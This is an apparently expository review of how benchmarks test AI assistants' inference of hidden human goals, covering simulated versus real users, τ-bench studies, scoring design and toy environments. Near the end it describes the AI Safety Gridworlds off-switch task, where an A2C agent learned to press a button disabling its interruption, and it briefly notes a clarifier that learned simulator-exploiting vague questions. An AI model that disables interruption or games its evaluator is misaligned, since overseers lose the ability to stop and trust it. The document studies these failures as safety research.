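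Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent with 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate to 23.0 percent. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions. As the limit increased, success rose from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suspect that long conversations distract the agent. These agents apparently can't ignore information they don't need, as the theorem that information never hurts assumes they can.

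The main weakness of this evidence is that the tasks depend so little on learning the goal. One of the agents succeeded 15.4 percent of the time without questions, 17.8 percent with the trained clarifier, and 18 percent when the customer explained everything in the first message, so most of its failures must have other causes. On the airline tasks, the trained clarifier led to slightly more success than the full explanation, 17.3 percent compared with 16 percent. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents handle details better when they arrive one at a time, but the difference amounts to less than one of the 50 airline tasks.

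REVOIR doesn't train with a simulator, so it can't learn this kind of trick, but its scores still depend on a simulator. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistants with an inattentive simulated user that answered a fifth of the clarifying questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest score when its first answer was final. As they made the user more dismissive, REVOIR and REIGN held up, while the ReAct assistants got visibly worse.

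Nine people also read recorded conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 conversations. They agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten rejections they disagreed with, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the condition the user was supposed to have in mind, so the simulator was arguably right. A real user who doesn't know the answer might well have accepted it too. The simulator is therefore likely to produce more corrections than real users would, including corrections of some mistakes they wouldn't notice.

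The people in this check read past conversations and did not ask the assistant any questions themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

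## Whether simulated people give the same results as real ones

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR only with simulated users. Such results help people choose an assistant only if real users would rank the candidates in the same order. Real users did so in two of the household tests, but those studies had ten or twelve participants. In the 2019 cooking study, the human-aware agent also did better overall with real partners, but its advantage was weaker than in simulation.

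Tests with simulated users can rank assistants correctly even when the scores are wrong. If the simulator raises every assistant's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the simulator helps some assistants more than others, for example by volunteering information that only the better ones would have asked for. A study that compares simulated and real users with a single assistant can reveal unrealistic behaviour, but it can't show whether a ranking would hold with real users.

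### What τ-bench hides

Two large comparisons from 2026 use τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier. In each of its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the customer has a written instruction that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to follow a list of company policies. A task succeeds if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state and the assistant's messages include the information the customer wanted.

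In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard of the right kind, they want to exchange only the thermostat. The assistant doesn't know this at the start, so the task has a hidden goal.

The results of Deng and colleagues suggest that τ-bench is a weak test of goal learning, because the customer can state the goal and much of the difficulty is in other parts of the task. But it is convenient for comparing simulated and real customers, since both can follow the same instructions.

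### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. On the retail tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of almost 9 points is more than twice the average gain that Deng and colleagues reported for their trained clarifier on τ-bench.

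The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The researchers chose the tasks so that these success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 50 percent.

With the American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, less than 5 points below the simulated average. The differences at the six levels were larger, averaging 15.1 points, but some went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. For example, the assistant succeeded with Americans 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60 percent of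 the time.

Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task would then count as one where it never succeeds. More simulated runs would probably have produced less extreme results. The small number of runs explains the results on the hardest tasks better than it explains the drop from 60 to 39 percent, but each level contains only three tasks, so either result could depend on one unusual task.

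The simulator also matched some groups better than others. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Assistant's success rate (%) | Average difference from simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
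| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would miss the 11-point gap between the American groups because it produces a single score for everyone.

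Changing the simulator's instructions did not reliably fix the mismatch. Telling it to be less polite brought its results closer to those of AAVE speakers and of Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of the other two groups. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city improved the match for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40 percent of those in simulation. But the participants were acting out goals that someone else had written. Real customers may explain their own goals badly but are unlikely to misread them, so some of these failures may come from the role-playing.

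### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 Americans play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They tested 31 simulators on the same tasks and used GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest one.

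The simulated customers gave more information than the real ones, and in a more orderly way. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed their name and postcode as a sentence fragment, later said they weren't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. The table shows some of the differences.

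| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

Simulated customers also pushed back less. When the assistant opened the wrong booking, one human customer bluntly repeated that it was wrong. In a similar mix-up, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and let the assistant choose where to start. A customer who goes along with mistakes gives the assistant less evidence about what they want. The size of the difference in pushback is uncertain because the researchers searched all the customers' messages for certain words and phrases without checking whether each match followed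 a mistake.

An index from 0 to 100 combined four measures of behaviour with how closely simulated people matched real ones in success rates and in ratings. Separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

An assistant's success rate is not a good measure of a simulator's realism either. The rate was lower with four models specially trained to imitate people or users than with real people, but these simulators scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think they simply had trouble following the task instructions.

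The researchers also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show uncertainty and express frustration. On 50 tasks, this made it more like people in some ways, but it exaggerated other behaviors, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people in the study talked only to GPT-5.2, so the results don't show whether the most realistic simulator would also rank assistants most accurately.

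### Training with one kind of user

An unrealistic simulator can also affect what an assistant learns. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, assistants trained with unrealistically efficient builders did worst when paired with other human models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of problem with real people.

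The researchers trained several copies of a small language model, each with a different simulator. The simplest simulator was a larger model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to chatbots. Every simulator received a hidden intent, such as wanting a text to be more concise. The judge models that supplied the training reward could also see the intent, but the assistant being trained could not.

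In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic and answered a few questions about what they wanted. Then, for at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side. They picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
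|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs. untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. with role-play | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, but a test with that same simulator would have suggested a large improvement. The next table shows the judge models' average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

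| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on a separate set of conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In the first row, the two trained assistants look equally good, and both beat the untrained one by 20 points. With a different simulator, the gap between the trained assistants is almost 10 points, in favor of the one people preferred. Even with role-playing simulators given real opening messages or added personalities, there is a gap of about 5 points. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest testing across simulators as a cheaper substitute for some studies with people.

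The fine-tuned simulators are imperfect substitutes for people. With both of them, the role-play assistant still scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, a difference people did not notice. One possible reason is that the same models appear to have judged these tests and supplied the training reward. If an assistant had learned to get high scores from those models, changing the simulator wouldn't reveal it.

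The human study also covers only writing and uses one small assistant model. Participants' reasons for their preferences included length and headings as well as how personal a reply felt. The win rates show which replies people preferred but don't measure how well each assistant worked out what they wanted.

### Planting defects in a simulator

Researchers who can't run a large human study might instead score the simulator for realism, but the score could miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) broke simulators on purpose to look for faults that such scores miss.

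The experiment started from real conversations in which people used assistants to build things such as web apps and games. GPT-5.6 Terra then played the users from written profiles, once normally and once with one of ten planted defects. A set of measures detected a defect if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the defective replays. Of three existing sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together detected six defects each and VISTA detected five. The table shows some of the defects they missed.

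| Defect in the simulated user | Missed by |
|---|---|
| Goes easy on one particular assistant | All three |
| Pursues a changed goal | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Forgets the user's requirements | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| Writes in a different style | VISTA |
| Switches to another language | SWE-Together |

The first defect matters most for rankings because it directly changes which assistant ranks higher. The combined scores of the existing sets were even higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for normal simulated users.

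The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten defects, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they designed the measures and the tests together. Detecting an average difference is also easier than finding individual bad conversations. For five defects that change the user's goal, requirements or manner, their best measure would rank a normal replay above a defective one only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

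It can also be unclear what counts as a changed goal. One person asked for help starting a video channel and chose alternate history as its topic after hearing the assistant's ideas. In the replay, the simulated user talked to another assistant and chose internet mysteries. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues counted this as a serious departure from the person's goal, while VISTA and SWE-Together gave the replay the top score for consistency. But the person had no topic in mind at first and might also have chosen differently after hearing other suggestions.

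The same study comes closest to testing whether simulators rank assistants as people do. Six simulators replayed 351 real conversations with nine assistants. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the users' reactions, and each assistant's score was based on

accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected

divided by the number of reactions. The reference ranking came from about 1,000 other real conversations per assistant, with the same judge labelling the reactions. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ:

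τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of assistants that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine assistants make 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's simulator had the highest agreement, at 0.67, which means 30 pairs were in the same order if there are no ties. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs, although it was more faithful to real users both as a group and individually.

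A more realistic simulator therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better ranking, although a difference of four pairs is weak evidence about which ranking is better. The reference ranking is also flawed, because it counts stopping as a sign of satisfaction even though people also stop when they give up.

### Perceived help and measured help

Comparing simulated users with people is harder when people's opinions disagree with the task score. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants reported success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in about a third of those it marked as successes. The automatic check may reject a solution that would have satisfied the customer, but the person may also fail to notice that a refund went to the wrong card.

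Simulated ratings don't resolve this. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. It also rated its willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher than people rated theirs on a five-option scale. It was slightly less likely than people to consider the task complete.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) reports an experiment that separates how people experience an assistant from how much it helps. A person walks to one of four numbered stations, and an assistant has to work out which one and bring the matching tool. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the assistant multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four. It commits to a station whose probability passes 0.95. The score is the number of steps until both players are at the right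 station.

One group of participants saw which stations the assistant had not ruled out as the goal, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third could not see it. The assistant inferred the goal in the same way for everyone, but participants who could see the remaining stations might have helped it by choosing a route that made their goal clearer.

Among the 279 participants in the analysis, the display made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928) or satisfaction scores (p = 0.11). In written answers, participants who could see the assistant's beliefs were more likely to describe deliberately adapting to it, while 36 percent of those who could not see them said its behaviour confused them. Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing the beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration, but this rests only on the written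 answers, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and the first author checked.

People's ratings in the GOMA study depended on what the assistant told them as well as on what it had inferred. Benchmarks should report ratings and task scores separately, because a combined score could make an assistant that explains itself well look better at learning goals than it is.

### What simulated users are still good for

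With simulated users, researchers can repeat a task with the same hidden goal thousands of times and change one part of the assistant at a time, which helps them find faults and learn why a method works. They can also use one simulator to find problems in another, as Suh and colleagues did, and early training runs can expose tricks such as the vague questions that Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to ask.

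Small differences between assistants' scores deserve much less trust. Changing the simulated customer moved one assistant's τ-bench score by 9 points, and many of the gaps between methods on CondAmbigQA were much smaller than that. Larger differences are more likely to hold with real people, as AssistanceZero's lead over the imitation-trained assistant did when 16 people replaced the simulated builder in Minecraft.

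Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing assistants broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Researchers would report whether the assistants ranked the same with people as with simulators. This check can confirm only fairly large differences between assistants. In the writing study, win rates were uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, even with at least 90 people and 450 choices per comparison.

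## What makes a benchmark separate goal learning from other ways to score

A study with enough people can show that one assistant helps more than another, but the difference may have little to do with what either has learned about the person's goal. The better assistant might move around more efficiently, know what people usually want, or have partners who adapt to it. Whether a benchmark can rule out these explanations depends mostly on its design. The table compares the design choices of the main environments. A dash means that only simulated people have taken part.

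| Environment | What is hidden | Possible goals | Who plays the person | Main score | Comparison policies | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and staples | Value of each item | Any θ from 0 to 1 | Calculated policy | Value of items made | Fixed output and known θ, by calculation | – |
| ChefWorld | Dish | 2 to 6 | Calculated policy | Share of right dishes | Literal assistant | 12 partners |
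| Two-shape block game | Shape | 2 | Calculated policy | Right blocks minus wrong ones | Fixed rules, by calculation | – |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | Gem | 4 | Scripted moves and an instruction | Right keys and doors, plan length | Literal instruction follower | 100 judges |
| ColorGrid | Colour, which can change | 3 | Trained agent | Points for both players | Copying program, follower told the colour | – |
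| Overcooked-AI | Nothing | 1 | Imitation of recorded play | Points for soups | Agent trained with the test partner | 60 partners |
| Watch-And-Help | Where objects belong | Combinations of 30 predicates | Planner | Success, speed-up | Random goal, true goal | 12 partners |
| Online Watch-And-Help | Where objects belong | 661 | Planner | Speed-up | True goal, empowerment | 10 partners |
| Construction grid | Two objects to join | 28 | Program that sometimes errs | Speed-up | Random goals | – |
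| Minecraft game | House | About 10⁴⁰⁰ | Imitation with planning | House completed, human actions | Person alone, expert human | 16 partners |
| ADAPT | Breakfast preferences | 16 personas | Language model | Preferences satisfied | Never asks, knows the preferences | – |
| CondAmbigQA as a game | Meaning of a question | Several per question | Language model | Judge's score for the answer | Direct answer, reference answer | 9 readers |
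| τ-bench | Customer's instruction | 165 tasks | Language model | Task success | No questions, full explanation | 451 in the largest study |

### Making the goal matter

A benchmark separates goal learning from other ways to score only if the assistant's best action depends on the person's hidden goal and the person's behaviour gives evidence about that goal. The original Overcooked fails the first condition because it has only one goal. The two-shape block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has two goals, but with a literal person, even the best assistant does no better than a fixed rule.

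As before, b is the probability that the person wants the wide shape. A program that always places its block beside the stack earns 1 + b points on average, and one that always finishes the tall shape earns 2(1 − b). The literal assistant, which is the best possible partner for a literal person, finishes the tall shape when b is below 1/3 and places its block beside the stack when b is above 1/3. It therefore earns the same score as the better of the two programs at every value of b, so changing b cannot make the score reveal goal learning.

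Adding a colour would fix the test. Suppose the person's block is red or blue, depending on the goal, and the assistant's block has to match. If both colours are equally common, a program that always picks red is right half the time, while an assistant that watches the person is always right. Copying a colour is a very simple form of goal learning, but the score would reflect it.

Doors, Keys and Gems shows why the second condition matters. The person's moves alone reveal little about which gem they want, so without the instructions, a good assistant would have little chance to show that it can infer the person's goal.

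### A score between two comparison assistants

A benchmark that includes a goal-blind assistant and a fully informed one can report how far another assistant gets from the first score towards the second:

normalised score = (score − goal-blind score) / (fully informed score − goal-blind score)

A value of 0 means the assistant did no better than one that ignores the person, and 1 means it did as well as if it had known the goal. The next table gives this value for results from three environments.

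| Test | Assistant | Goal-blind score | Assistant's score | Fully informed score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block game, b = 0.2, literal person | Literal | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Block game, b = 0.2, literal person | Pragmatic | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Block game, b = 0.2, pedagogic person | Either | 2.0 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 2.0 | Undefined |
| Paperclips, person who never teaches | Literal | 51.5 | 69.0 | 69.28 | 0.98 |
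| ADAPT | ReAct | 27.5 | 36.1 | 65.5 | 0.23 |
| ADAPT | Reflection-DPO | 27.5 | 44.1 | 65.5 | 0.44 |
| ADAPT | Asks before every action | 27.5 | 52.1 | 65.5 | 0.65 |

With a pedagogic person in the block game, both comparison policies earn 2.0, so the formula would divide by zero and the test can't measure goal learning.

The literal assistant's score of 0.50 is also too high, because it is measured against a goal-blind program that always places its block beside the stack. The program that always finishes the tall shape earns 1.6, the same as the literal assistant. It isn't strictly goal-blind, since it uses the position of the person's block, but it infers nothing about the goal. Measured from that baseline, the literal assistant scores (1.6 − 1.6) / (2.0 − 1.6) = 0. Designers should therefore look for the strongest policy that does not infer the goal and use it as the baseline.

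The comparison assistants also need the same language model, planner and background knowledge as the assistant under test. REVOIR's best version satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences in ADAPT, which would be a normalised score of 0.75. But its prompt included 12 example personas. Giving these to the goal-blind assistant too would probably have raised that assistant's score, and so lowered REVOIR's normalised score.

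A value above 1 shows that the upper comparison is too weak. In *DuoCook* (2026), a test modelled on Overcooked, one model controls both cooks. The test includes a hand-written program that has information the models lack, yet two of the five models completed more orders than the program. *DuoCook* claims only that the program shows what is attainable, not what is best.

If the two comparison scores are close together, the formula also magnifies noise. In CondAmbigQA, they are about 0.13 apart for Llama 3.1 8B, so a change of 0.01 in the judge's average score moves the normalised score by almost 0.08.

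### Predicting a goal and helping with it

A benchmark could avoid some of these problems by asking the assistant to name the goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by itself. Simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that a few places are closed. A model predicts the pedestrian's destination from some of their earlier walks and the beginning of the current one.

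| Method | Correct halfway, familiar pedestrians (%) | Correct halfway, new pedestrians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| The researchers' model | 36.3 | 36.1 |
| Bayesian method that knows how pedestrians choose routes | 34.8 | 40.4 |

Guessing uniformly at random would be right about 4 percent of the time. The Bayesian method comes close to the best prediction the evidence allows, which makes it a useful third comparison for an assistance benchmark. A fully informed assistant is given the destination at the start, but even this nearly ideal method identifies it only about a third of the time halfway through the walk. An assistant with a normalised score of 0.5 might therefore be inferring the goal about as well as possible.

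Whether such predictions help depends on what the assistant can do with them. Suppose that a robot can save a pedestrian 10 steps by preparing the right destination at the halfway point, but wastes 6 of their steps if it prepares the wrong one. With 35 percent accuracy, acting on the best guess gives

0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 6 = −0.4

steps on average. After 90 percent of the route, the Bayesian method is right 68 percent of the time. If only 2 steps are left to save by then, acting still loses about 0.6. A robot that could do something useful for several destinations at once might help early on with exactly the same predictions.

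The construction grid provides direct evidence of this gap, since Gemini-3-Flash predicted the person's target better than chance but produced no speed-up.

An assistant's help can also change what a person believes, for example when it tells them that a café is closed. The assistant then needs to know what the person would do instead, and accuracy at predicting destinations on ordinary walks is poor evidence that it does. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of their model that represents beliefs, this accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point.

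They also changed a pedestrian's beliefs or preferences halfway through a walk and made the same change in the model's estimate of them. The model's new first choice matched the simulator's in only 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the condition. The simulator chooses partly at random, so even a perfect model would sometimes miss. The simulator's choice was among the model's top five in 33 to 47 percent of cases, well above chance. The experiment has no assistant, so it shows what a helper might lack but not that a helper would fail.

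### Rare goals and unfamiliar conditions

An agent can score well on average and still fail completely on rare goals, as happens in the block game when almost everyone wants the tall shape. The pedestrian study has a similar problem. The model also had to judge whether the pedestrian believed each of the 24 places was open, and it was right 76.1 percent of the time. But no pedestrian believed that more than five places were closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right about at least 19 of the 24, or 79 percent.

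For this reason, Doering and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall, for the places that pedestrians believed were closed. Their model scored 33.3 percent, while the program that always answers "open" would score 0. An assistance benchmark can similarly report normalised scores for each goal, or for common and rare goals separately, next to the average.

Tests also need goals and partners that were absent from the assistant's training. The private codes in OvercookedV2 worked with copies of the agent but failed with other partners. When researchers test assistants with several human models, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, the results for each pairing are more useful than their average. One reason is that a pragmatic assistant can look worse than a literal one simply because the designer chose a literal partner, which follows from the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved.

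The rules can be new as well. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) wrote three variants of Doors, Keys and Gems. In one, each door needs two keys. In another, a key opens every door of its colour, and in the third, a key opens only a door of a different colour. Every picture in the variants also appears with the original rules, so the same moves can point to a different gem. A model that has memorised which paths lead to which gems can't do well under both sets of rules. The researchers compared the models' ratings of the possible gems with those of about 20 people per variant. They found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often failed to combine the written rules with the picture.

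### Penalties for wrong help, delay and questions

If wrong help carries no penalty, an assistant can score by trying everything. Suppose there are k equally likely options, the right one earns r points and each wrong one loses c. An assistant that chooses at random then averages

(r − (k − 1)c) / k

This is zero when c = r/(k − 1). ColorGrid has three colours, so with a reward of 2, the penalty must be 1. The trained follower learned to favour the right colour only in that setting.

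*ColorGrid* argues that in the real world, many actions do harm and only a few help. To keep assistants from learning to do nothing, designers can phase in a harsh penalty for harmful actions during training and apply it in full during the test. The ColorGrid researchers phased in theirs between steps 4 million and 10 million of an 80-million-step training run.

A benchmark should also penalize delay, or an assistant can score well by waiting until the goal is obvious. Watch-And-Help subtracts a little reward for every step, and the Minecraft game makes early blocks worth more than late ones.

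The right penalty for asking a question is harder to choose. ADAPT has none, but its published scores and question counts show that the penalty would affect which assistant ranks first. The table lists the assistant that would rank first at each penalty level.

| Points lost per question | Highest-ranked assistant |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.65 | Asks before every action |
| 0.65 to 1.07 | Reflection-DPO |
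| 1.07 to 3.7 | ReAct |
| More than 3.7 | Never asks |

Any of the four can win depending on the penalty for asking questions, and nothing in the benchmark determines the right penalty. It is better to report preferences satisfied and questions asked separately, and to state the penalties at which the ranking changes, than to combine the two measures using one arbitrary penalty.

### Keeping other skills from deciding the result

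An assistant may know that the person wants a plate on the table and still fail to put it there, as the assistant with learned movements often did in Watch-And-Help. Language models have similar trouble with low-level control. *NestRL* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as one of the cooks in Overcooked and let it choose high-level actions. When the researchers had language models choose every movement instead, the models often failed even at jobs that one cook can do alone.

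Designers can avoid this by having a planner carry out the assistant's decisions and by describing the scene in text. DuoCook's game engine handles navigation and pauses while the model generates a response. But a planner can hide bad goal inference, as it did in the construction grid, where an assistant that helped with random goals did no measurable harm.

### Enough independent episodes

For a success rate p measured over n independent episodes, the 95 percent interval extends about

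1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

in each direction. With four equally likely gems, guessing is right 25 percent of the time. If an assistant picks the right gem 35 percent of the time, it takes 88 problems before the interval excludes 25 percent. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time, it takes 323. An assistant whose true rate is 30 or 35 percent will do worse than that in about half of all tests, so designers should plan for roughly twice as many problems.

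Episodes with the same person are not independent. Doering and colleagues tested whether marking a place as closed in the model's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs made the model less likely to predict that place. The effect appeared highly significant across 206 walks by familiar pedestrians (p = 0.0001), but was borderline when the researchers used one average for each of the 15 pedestrians (p = 0.052). With 15 new pedestrians, the effect was significant even when averaged this way (p = 0.0006).

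Results also vary between training runs. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play Overcooked with agents trained by different methods. For each method, the researchers trained eight agents from different random seeds and drew one at random for each person, so one lucky training run couldn't decide the result. *DuoCook* has only one run per kitchen and condition, and presents its rankings as purely descriptive.

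### Where these principles conflict

When the number of episodes is limited, reporting results by goal leaves fewer episodes for each result. The construction grid has 28 possible goals, so a full test with 88 episodes per goal would take 2,464 episodes. Zhang and colleagues ran 20, with three random seeds each. A program can play thousands of games, but studies with people can only report results for a few groups of goals.

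A benchmark also has to compromise on how much the person reveals about the goal. If one action reveals it, as usually happens in ColorGrid, a simple copying program is enough to do well. If people reveal very little, even an ideal observer stays close to the goal-blind score, and the test can't separate good assistants from bad ones.

In the Minecraft game, some useful jobs are meant to require little knowledge of the house. These jobs give an assistant something to learn from early in training, but they also let it earn points before it has learned much about the goal. Scoring foundations and decorations separately would still give the assistant something to learn from early on, and would show which points required more knowledge.

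Large sets of goals are more realistic, but they make it harder to calculate how well an ideal observer would do. A researcher can do this by hand for the block game, but nobody can do it exactly for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If an assistant does worse there than a fully informed one, the cause could be poor inference or a lack of evidence.

Held-out partners can also be too unfamiliar. An assistant can't be expected to understand someone who uses an arbitrary private code, and failing with such a partner is weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary people. Partners should differ in the ways people do, which again raises the problem of making simulated people realistic.

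### Recent models and public answers

A benchmark is saturated when good assistants score so close to the fully informed one that the benchmark can no longer rank them. The paperclip game is nearly saturated by construction, since a literal assistant already scores 0.98. A low raw score doesn't show that a benchmark can still measure differences in goal learning. In *DuoCook*, models completed between 7.5 and 35 percent of orders, but they already knew what the orders were, so their scores don't measure how well they learn goals.

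Published runs of the strongest 2026 models on the small environments are hard to find. The GPT-6.1 Sol experiment in *NestRL* is an exception, but it measures how well the model works with different partners in Overcooked, not whether it can discover a hidden goal. Other 2026 studies used earlier or smaller models. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), people built a structure with a robot running GPT-5.4 nano, each with a private view of the target. The researchers chose that model to reduce delay and cost.

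No results seem to be available for a 2026 frontier model on ChefWorld, the two-shape block game or ColorGrid. These games may be trivial for such models, but this is a guess until someone tests the models alongside the comparison policies.

It is also unclear whether the public tasks are in the models' training data. Memorising them would help more on some benchmarks than on others. A model that knew ColorGrid's rules still wouldn't know the current colour, because the game draws it at random. ADAPT's personas, τ-bench's customer instructions and CondAmbigQA's reference answers are fixed texts, so a model that had seen them might recognise a task and recall the hidden goal. The block game has so few moves that a model could remember the solution.

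Designers can test whether an assistant learns the goal from the person by keeping the opening scene and the scored goal the same but replacing the person's later behaviour with that of someone who wants something else. An assistant that relies on the person should then do badly. If an assistant still scores well above the goal-blind assistant, it must be getting the goal from somewhere else, such as memory or a clue in the opening scene. To make memory less useful, designers can also write new personas and instructions for each round of testing and publish them only afterwards.

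## What results in toy environments can and cannot show about alignment methods

A benchmark with new goals and good comparison policies can show that an assistant learned what a person wanted in one artificial task. The result is harder to interpret as evidence about the method that produced the assistant, because researchers hope to use such methods on much more capable systems and for goals that are much harder to specify than a house made of blocks.

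### Why researchers use small tasks

In a small enough game, a researcher can calculate the best possible result and disprove a general claim with a single example. The paperclip game disproved the idea that an expert demonstration is always the best way to teach. Small games also make causes easier to find. In the Minecraft game, researchers could tell that PPO failed to build because of the penalty for wrong blocks, and the same explanation should apply to any task in which most of an untrained assistant's actions do harm.

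Small tasks also make it easier to reject bad methods. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe their environments as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world where testing is much harder. None of their nine environments contains a person whose goal the agent has to learn, because reward-learning problems were harder to turn into grids. Instead, each has a visible reward, which the agent learns to maximise, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers wanted.

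In the off-switch task, an agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The short route crosses a square that has a 50 percent chance of holding the agent until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables this interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the task and lists the routes as 8 and 12 steps long. The short route therefore earns 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, or −29 on average, while the longer route always earns 38. The agent earns more visible reward on average by pressing the button, but the designers want it to accept interruptions. Their hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the short route scores higher, by 42 to 38.

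Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the task. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow went straight to the goal, as theory predicted from how Rainbow learns. Connecting a difference in behaviour to the learning rule would have been much harder in a more complex environment.

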